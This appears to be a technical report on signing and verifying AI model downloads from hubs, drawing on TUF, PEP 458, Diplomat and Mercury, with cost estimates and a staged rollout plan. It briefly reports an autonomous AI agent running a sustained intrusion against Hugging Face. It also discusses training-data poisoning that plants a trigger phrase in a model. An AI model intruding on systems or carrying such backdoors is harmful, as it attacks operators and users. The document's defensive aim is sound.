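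Model downloads are better protected in transit than apt packages were, because loaders normally use HTTPS and a single central site, whereas apt usually relied on plain HTTP and outside mirrors. An attacker therefore has to break into the hub or its delivery network, take over a publisher's account, or persuade the user to switch to a mirror. This probably explains why the lack of signatures has caused less concern for models than it did in Debian.

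The comparison between Linux distributions and model hubs fails because they differ in who can publish files. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, contrasts Debian's vetted packagers with the sites that distribute libraries for languages such as Python, which accept finished files from anyone with an account. If such a site signs everything, an upload from a stolen account gets the same signature as a genuine release. Model hubs also accept finished files from anyone with an account, so signing everything there would have the same weakness.

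A signature tied to the publisher does better, but it can also fail. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, which makes popular image-recognition software. According to Nesbitt, the first malicious releases came from the project's own automated release process and had valid signed statements of their origin. The attackers uploaded later releases with a stolen token, without such statements. A client that required signed statements of origin would have blocked only the later releases.

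Large models also have no practical equivalent of reproducible builds. Retraining one would cost too much, many publishers don't release the data, and even the same data and code rarely produce identical weights.

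## Building automatic verification into model hubs and loaders

A hub that accepts models from anyone is more like the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main site for Python libraries, than like Debian. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) is a detailed plan for PyPI to sign a list of everything on the site and for pip, the program that installs Python packages, to check that list by default. The plan had still not reached production in July 2024, according to the EuroPython conference talk *It's happening* (2024). Much of it would suit a model hub, which could combine it with the OpenSSF format that NVIDIA and IBM already use to sign models.

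### The hub's signature or the publisher's

The easiest option is for the hub to sign every upload automatically with its own key, as PEP 458 proposes for PyPI. Publishers don't have to do anything, and a loader needs only the hub's key. At Hugging Face, this would let a loader detect a file that the delivery network or a mirror had altered.

A hub's signature shows only that the hub listed the file, so a file uploaded from a stolen account would be signed too. The signing key also has to be available to the hub's servers because so many new projects appear each day, as *Diplomat* (Kuppusamy, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2016) points out. An intruder on those servers can therefore use the key. Such a break-in is realistic. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report, mentions an autonomous AI agent that ran a sustained intrusion against Hugging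 Face.

A publisher's signature still protects users after such a break-in if the private key is stored elsewhere. But the loader must know which key belongs to which publisher. PyPI let developers upload OpenPGP signatures for years without solving this problem. *Diplomat* reports that only 4% of projects listed a signature, and that 0.7% of users downloaded any during a month in 2014. PyPI has since disabled these signatures, according to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024). It now accepts attestations, which are signed statements of a package's origin. Projects that publish through PyPI's standard automated process produce them by default, as Sigstore explains.

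OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google and OpenSSF built to sign models on Kaggle, Google's model hub. Publishers upload models with their usual tools. Kaggle then confirms the uploader's identity to Sigstore, gets a short-lived certificate in that person's name, signs the model and stores the signature beside it. This solves the naming problem because the signer's identity is the account name that users already see. However, Kaggle also checks the signature and displays the result. An intruder who controlled the hub could therefore forge the identity, the signature and the "signed" label, and the main evidence would be an unexpected entry in Sigstore's public log.

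Using both hub and publisher signatures seems best. The hub would sign everything, and loaders would also require a publisher's signature for any name whose owner had registered a key. This proposal extrapolates from the work on PyPI, and no model hub seems to have announced such a plan. NVIDIA hardly has to choose between the two for the models it has signed since March 2025, because it both publishes them and runs the catalog.

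### Roles and delegations in The Update Framework

The Update Framework, on which PEP 458 is based, divides signing among four roles. The last column shows where PEP 458 would keep each role's keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where the keys are |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, including its own | Offline |
| Targets | File hashes and sizes, or a list of others who may sign for some files | Offline |
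| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | On the server |
| Timestamp | The hash and version of the current snapshot file | On the server |

Clients download the timestamp file at every check, which is why it is separate from the snapshot file. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that the timestamp file should stay small, while the snapshot file grows with the number of signers.

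A role can require several signatures. It can also delegate, which means naming other keys and the files they may sign for. For a model hub, a simplified list of delegations might look like this:

```
1.  example-lab/*   keys A and B, both required   stop here
2.  *               the hub's key
```

A loader reads the list from the top. For a model from example-lab, it requires signatures from both of the lab's keys. If either signature is missing, "Stop here" makes the loader reject the model instead of trying the second line. Without that instruction, an intruder with the hub's key could sign a fake model in the lab's name.

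The intruder could also try to change the list. If the hub signs the list with a key on its servers, the intruder can replace the lab's keys. If the hub signs it offline, new publishers have to wait for an administrator. *Diplomat* avoids both problems by splitting the list into three parts, which the client reads in order:

1. Claimed projects, whose developers sign their own files. Administrators sign this part offline.
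2. Rarely updated projects, whose files the administrators sign directly with an offline key.
3. New projects, which the server can add immediately with its own key.

Every few weeks, the administrators move the new projects into the first part, so an intruder can tamper only with projects added since the last move. With this arrangement on PyPI, an intruder who went unnoticed for a month would have put fewer than 1% of users at risk.

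The second part would be especially useful for models. According to The AI Wire, 13 of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face date from 2022, and none from 2026. The publisher of such an old model may not want to set up signing for it, but the hub could sign it offline once, and the signature would rarely need to change.

### Which publishers matter most

A hub would not need every publisher to register a key. *Diplomat* estimates from PyPI's request logs that 73% of users would have been protected from an intruder at PyPI if developers had signed the most popular 1% of projects (406 projects), and 96% if they had signed the top 10%.

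Model downloads are at least as concentrated. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of Hugging Face's 2.96 million public model repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. An earlier study, *The AI Community Building the Future?*, found that 1% of models accounted for 99% of downloads.

But persuading a few dozen large companies to sign would still leave many downloads unsigned. Models published by individuals and loosely organized groups account for about half of all downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). Many of these publishers will never manage a signing key, so signing through an existing account, as on Kaggle, is probably the only method they would use.

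### Mercury and the cost of preventing rollback

Replay attacks, also called rollback attacks, work mainly on software that the user hasn't installed yet, because the client doesn't know the software's current version. The Update Framework originally solved this by having each client download every project's signed file from the site, which was safe but used a lot of bandwidth.

Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos (2017), in *Mercury*, found a cheaper way. The hub signs one list with the version number of each project's file, and the client uses it as follows:

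1. It downloads the changes to the list since its last visit.
2. It checks that no project's number has gone down.
3. It downloads the developer's signed file for the one project it wants, and checks that this file has the version number in the list.

Even an intruder with the hub's key can't roll a project back to a version older than the one the client saw on its last visit. The intruder can instead raise a version number so that the client rejects the developer's genuine file as too old, which is called a fast-forward attack. This only blocks an installation, and an intruder at the hub could do that anyway by refusing to send the file. To recover, administrators replace the hub's key through the root role, and clients discard their old lists.

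The researchers measured the extra data using 69.9 million PyPI downloads from spring 2014, when the site had almost 60,000 projects. The percentages compare the extra data with an average package of 660 KB. The last column scales the extra data for a first visit up to 2.96 million models, assuming it grows in proportion to the number of projects, as it did in their tests.

| System | First visit | Return after a month | First visit with 2.96 million models |
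|---|---|---|---|
| Original Update Framework | 20 MB (3,092%) | 2.1 MB (320%) | About 1 GB |
| Mercury with hashes | 2.4 MB (360%) | 156 KB (24%) | About 119 MB |
| Mercury | 319 KB (48%) | 23 KB (3.5%) | About 16 MB |

The version with hashes is for sites with untrusted mirrors. Without the hashes, a mirror that had stolen one developer's key could substitute a false file with the right version number. The Update Framework has since adopted Mercury's method and makes the hashes optional.

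A 16 MB download is acceptable for models. It is 5% of the 321 MB file in Hugging Face's cache example, and most models are larger. But a cloud server or container that starts without stored data has to repeat this first-visit download every time, so a smaller one would still help.

PEP 458 sorts PyPI's files into 16,384 groups, called bins, according to a hash of each file's name. The client calculates which bin it needs and downloads only that bin. In 2019, PEP 458 estimated that this would add 5 to 9% to an average download for a returning user and 69% for a new one. With 2.96 million models and one entry each, a bin would hold about 181 entries. Using PEP 458's estimate of the size of an entry, a returning user would download about 170 KB and a new one about 1.5 MB, both less than half a percent of the 321 MB file.

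Bins alone would protect against mirrors but not against an intruder with the hub's key. The hub could add Mercury's protection for the 44,000 most downloaded models by listing their version numbers individually. Clients would then download roughly 240 KB more on their first visit.

### Revisions, expiry dates and offline copies

A hub could sign one top-level file for the whole site or leave each model with its own signature. As with packages, only the top-level file shows whether a model's files are current, but someone who receives a model on a disk needs the model's own signature. The two methods work well together because the top-level file can contain the hash of each model's signed list.

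The entry for a model also has to cover revision names. Otherwise, a mirror could send an old commit to someone who asks for main. With invented hashes, an entry could look like this:

```
example-lab/demo-70b     entry version 12
  main   commit 9c1f...  signed list has hash a41f...
  v1.0   commit 52d0...  signed list has hash 7c1e...
```

The entry's version number can only go up, but the entry keeps older revisions, so researchers who need version 1.0 to repeat an experiment can still get it. In Mercury's example, the current file for the Django web framework lists both versions 1.7 and 1.8.

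PEP 458 would have PyPI's frequently changing metadata files expire after one day, and those signed offline after a year. The one-day limit requires constant automatic signing. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this the most controversial part of The Update Framework, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The threat is probably even narrower for models, which seldom receive urgent fixes. An expiry date would mainly stop a mirror from continuing to offer a model that the hub had withdrawn as malicious, so a limit of a week might be enough.

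Publishers' own signatures shouldn't expire on such a schedule, because many popular models no longer have a maintainer to renew them. Relying on people to sign regularly is risky even at an active site. Mercury includes an optional monthly signature with an offline key. Docker and the hosting platform Flynn left it out, partly because an administrator might forget to sign, and users would then think they were under attack.

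Metadata could expire during a large download, since a 140 GB model takes more than three hours at 100 megabits per second. The Update Framework deals with this by recording the time when an update starts and using that time for every expiry check until the update ends.

A computer without an internet connection can check a model's signature but not whether the model is current. The OpenSSF format is convenient for these computers because, according to Red Hat, a publisher who signs through Sigstore produces one file containing the list of hashes, the signature and the other data needed to check it. A loader could reasonably load a verified copy even after the hub's metadata has expired, but refuse new files until it has fresh metadata.

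### Getting the first key to the loader

PEP 458 would include the root file, which lists the trusted keys, in pip. A later root file needs enough signatures from both the old keys and the new ones. A client with version 1 can therefore check version 2, then use version 2 to check version 3, without asking the user anything. PyPI would keep all old root files permanently, so even a client that had been switched off for years could catch up. This avoids the trouble that Debian users have when they miss a key change.

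Hugging Face is well placed to do the same because it runs the hub and writes the huggingface_hub library. It could add the root file in an ordinary update to the library. However, most people get the library from PyPI, so their first key would be only as safe as that download.

The root keys need strong protection. If attackers steal enough of them, the hub has to distribute new ones by some other route, such as a new release of the loader. By then the attackers may already have installed malware on users' computers. PEP 458 recommends that several people hold one root key each and that at least two of them sign every change. FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, a specification for a finance-industry software project, requires two root signatures.

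PEP 458 recommends Ed25519 keys, which looked safer before the NSA's warning of December 2026. A hub that starts now could require signatures from both a conventional key and a post-quantum key. An attacker would then have to break both algorithms, whereas apt would accept a file with only one of the two signatures.

Delegations could also spare users from entering a publisher's identity. If the hub's signed list linked the Granite models to the address IBM signs with, the loader could look up that address. The Update Framework lists keys instead of accounts, but adopters can define new key types, so this seems feasible.

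A company with its own hub would add that hub's root file to its loaders. The Update Framework keeps the keys for each site separate, so the company couldn't use its key to sign for Hugging Face's models.

### Checking at download and at load

Google recommends checking a model's signature when someone uploads it to a hub, when someone selects it for an application, and before using it in another training run. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes building the signing library into hubs and into frameworks such as PyTorch, so that the command that saves a model also signs it. It lets users decide whether to check the signature themselves or rely on the hub's check. The hub's check would not detect changes made to a file after it left the hub.

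A loader can check a model file when it arrives or when the program reads it into memory. Checking on arrival takes little extra computation, because the loader can hash the data as it comes in and reject a bad file before anything uses it. But a model may stay on disk for months, often in a directory that many people on a research cluster share. Someone who can write to that directory could change the file after the check.

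Checking at load catches such changes if the loader does it carefully. Many loaders map a safetensors file into memory, so the operating system reads each part from disk only when the program needs it. If the loader hashes the whole file first and then uses the mapping, the contents can change in between, much as a package could in the apt flaw of November 2026.

It is safer to read each piece of the file into private memory, hash it there and pass that same copy to the graphics processor. This requires a separate hash for each piece. Linux's fs-verity feature does something similar for ordinary files. It makes a file read-only and checks each block against a tree of hashes whenever a program reads that block.

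Checking a model both at download and when loading it seems worthwhile for shared storage. On a personal computer, checking at download is probably enough, since someone who can change the stored model can usually change the loader too.

### How long it takes to hash 140 GB

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Checking the signature takes a fraction of a second, so nearly all the verification time goes into hashing the files.

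SHA-256 speeds vary widely between processors. These commands measure the speed of one core and then hash a model's files on eight cores at once:

```
openssl speed -evp sha256 -bytes 16384
find . -name '*.safetensors' -print0 | xargs -0 -n 1 -P 8 sha256sum
```

A rough assumption is that a core without special SHA instructions hashes 0.5 GB per second and a fast core with them hashes 2 GB per second. A solid-state drive that reads 3 GB per second takes 47 seconds to read the whole model, even without hashing.

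| Method | Hashing at 0.5 GB/s per core | Hashing at 2 GB/s per core |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 280 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Eight cores | 35 seconds | 9 seconds |

With eight cores, even the slower processor hashes data faster than the drive can read it, so a loader that hashes while reading would add little to the 47 seconds. With one slow core, loading would take almost five minutes, and people who restart their servers often would be tempted to turn the check off.

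Hashing during a download adds almost no time. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the model takes about 19 minutes to download. The data arrives at 0.125 GB per second, and one slow core can easily hash it at that rate.

SHA-256 processes a file in order, so several cores can't share the work of computing a single ordinary hash. This is mostly solved by the usual practice of splitting a large model into many files, which separate cores can hash at the same time. Dividing the files into chunks with their own hashes lets cores share the work within a file too. With chunks of 64 MB, the model has about 2,190 hashes, which take up 70 KB. If one chunk arrives damaged, the loader downloads only those 64 MB again instead of the whole file.

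Chunks help even more when several machines split a model between them. If each of eight servers loads one-eighth of the weights, each hashes only 17.5 GB, which takes 35 seconds on one slow core. A signed list might be able to reuse the chunk hashes from Hugging Face's Xet storage.

### From warnings to refusal

PEP 458 recommends that pip check signatures by default and provide an override called `--unsafely-disable-package-verification`, a deliberately long name meant to help users understand the risk. A loader could do the same, but it should limit the override to one model at a time, because people tend to leave such settings in their scripts.

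PEP 458 would let PyPI offer a new file before signing the metadata for it, and pip would tell the user that full protection was not yet available. This allowance is less convincing, because the situation looks the same to the user as a mirror adding a false file. PEP 458 estimates that signing is fast enough to produce a thousand or more snapshots per second, so the client could wait for the signature.

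If a check fails, the loader should return an error code so that automated systems can detect the failure. It should never display a prompt that a script can't answer. It could continue to use an older copy that it had already verified, with a clear warning.

A model hub could move from warnings to refusal faster than apt did, because it can sign every existing model itself without waiting for the publishers. The following sequence is a suggestion based on apt's history, and no hub has proposed it:

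| Stage | What the loader does | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses a large file if its SHA-256 hash differs from the hub's | Nothing, since the hub already sends the hash |
| 2 | Warns if the hub's signature is missing or wrong | The hub signs all existing and new models |
| 3 | Refuses the model in the same cases | Warnings become rare |
| 4 | Also refuses a model without its publisher's signature, if the publisher has registered a key | Publishers register keys |

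The first stage needs no new keys and could start right away. In the fourth stage, a publisher who has registered a key shouldn't be able to withdraw it quietly, because a thief with access to the account would then withdraw it the same way. The hub could delay withdrawals for a few weeks and notify everyone who manages the account.

Most models would never reach the fourth stage and wouldn't need to, because the loader would accept them based on the hub's signature and report that the publisher had not signed. Old loaders would keep working throughout, because the files would stay where they are.

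PyPI's experience is a warning against waiting for the complete design. PEP 458 went on hold in 2019 until there was money for the work. PEP 480, which would add developers' own signatures, had to wait for PEP 458. Comparing hashes takes a few lines of code and would have been useful all along.

### Fine-tuned, merged and quantized copies

Many people use altered copies of models instead of the originals. Fine-tuning trains a model further on new data, merging combines the weights of several models, and quantizing stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB. All three change the files, so the original publisher's signature no longer matches.

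Most converted copies of models come from people other than the original publisher. The AI Wire reports that Hugging Face had 28,531 conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models to GGUF, a format popular on personal computers, and Qwen had published only 54 of them. A loader that accepted only the original publisher's signature would reject nearly all of these conversions.

The person who makes a copy can sign it and record its source:

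```
name        someone/demo-70b-4bit
made from   example-lab/demo-70b, commit 9c1f...
tool        converter version 1.4, 4-bit setting
result      demo-70b-4bit.gguf has hash 5e08...
[signature of the person who converted it]
```

This shows who made the copy and what they say they did, but it doesn't prove that they started from the genuine model or followed the stated steps. Someone else can often check a quantized copy by running the same tool on the original and comparing the results. Many merges should be repeatable too, because they are ordinary arithmetic. Repeating a fine-tuning run exactly is seldom practical.

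A hub could therefore do the common conversions itself. In a forum discussion of PEP 458, a participant pointed out that Fedora can vouch that its build system built a package from particular source code, while PyPI can vouch only for what someone uploaded. A hub that quantized a signed model on its own machines could likewise vouch that the result came from that model. To limit the computing time this would take, the hub could do it only for the most popular models and settings.

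Publishers can also avoid part of the problem by releasing fine-tuned models as adapters, as some already do. An adapter is a small file of changes that the loader applies to the original weights, so the loader can check the original and the adapter separately, each against its own publisher's signature. A cautious user with enough disk space can also download the signed original and quantize it themselves.

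### The objection that open hubs have no curators

Without a distribution's curation, a model hub would sign harmful models along with good ones. PyPI's community raised this objection to PEP 458. One participant in the forum thread *PEP 458* wrote that signing would not stop malicious packages uploaded in the normal way, which made up "currently 100% of the malicious packages we're aware of". Another knew of no case in which anyone had corrupted PyPI's stored files in a way the new checks would detect.

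The objection is correct about malicious uploads. Having loaders refuse files that the hub's malware scan has marked as unsafe would probably do more than signatures to reduce the number of harmful models people load this year. A hub should also avoid labels such as "verified", which users could easily read as "safe".

Signatures are still worth having. The absence of known attacks on PyPI's storage is weak evidence about the future, because attackers have had an easier method. The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that hub operators can't assume nobody will try to attack their storage. Publishers' signatures also address the replacement of a genuine publisher's model after review, which curation alone can't.

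Signatures also let others curate models. Participants in the PyPI discussion said companies set up private mirrors of packages they had approved. A company, university or government agency could do the same for models by signing a list of the exact versions it had reviewed, and its loaders would refuse everything else. The public hub could stay open to everyone while each organization applied its own standards.

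### What a signature can't show about a model's behavior

A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the signer signed them, but not what data the publisher used for training or how the model will behave. If someone poisoned the training data so that the model gives harmful answers after a certain phrase, the publisher may sign the model without knowing. The signature check will then succeed on every computer, as the package checks did with the xz back door.

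People can read a program's source code, though they often don't, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way and rule out hidden behavior. Testing helps but can miss a trigger the testers don't think to try.

A model that behaves well in one setting can behave differently in another, because its answers depend on the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, the template that arranges a conversation, and the instructions that an application adds. The signed list should therefore include the tokenizer and the template as well as the weights. It can't cover the application's instructions, because the publisher never sees them.

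A signature can make safety tests more useful by identifying exactly which files the testers examined. A laboratory could publish its results with the hash of the model's signed list, and a loader could confirm that the user has the same files. A quantized or fine-tuned copy would need its own tests.
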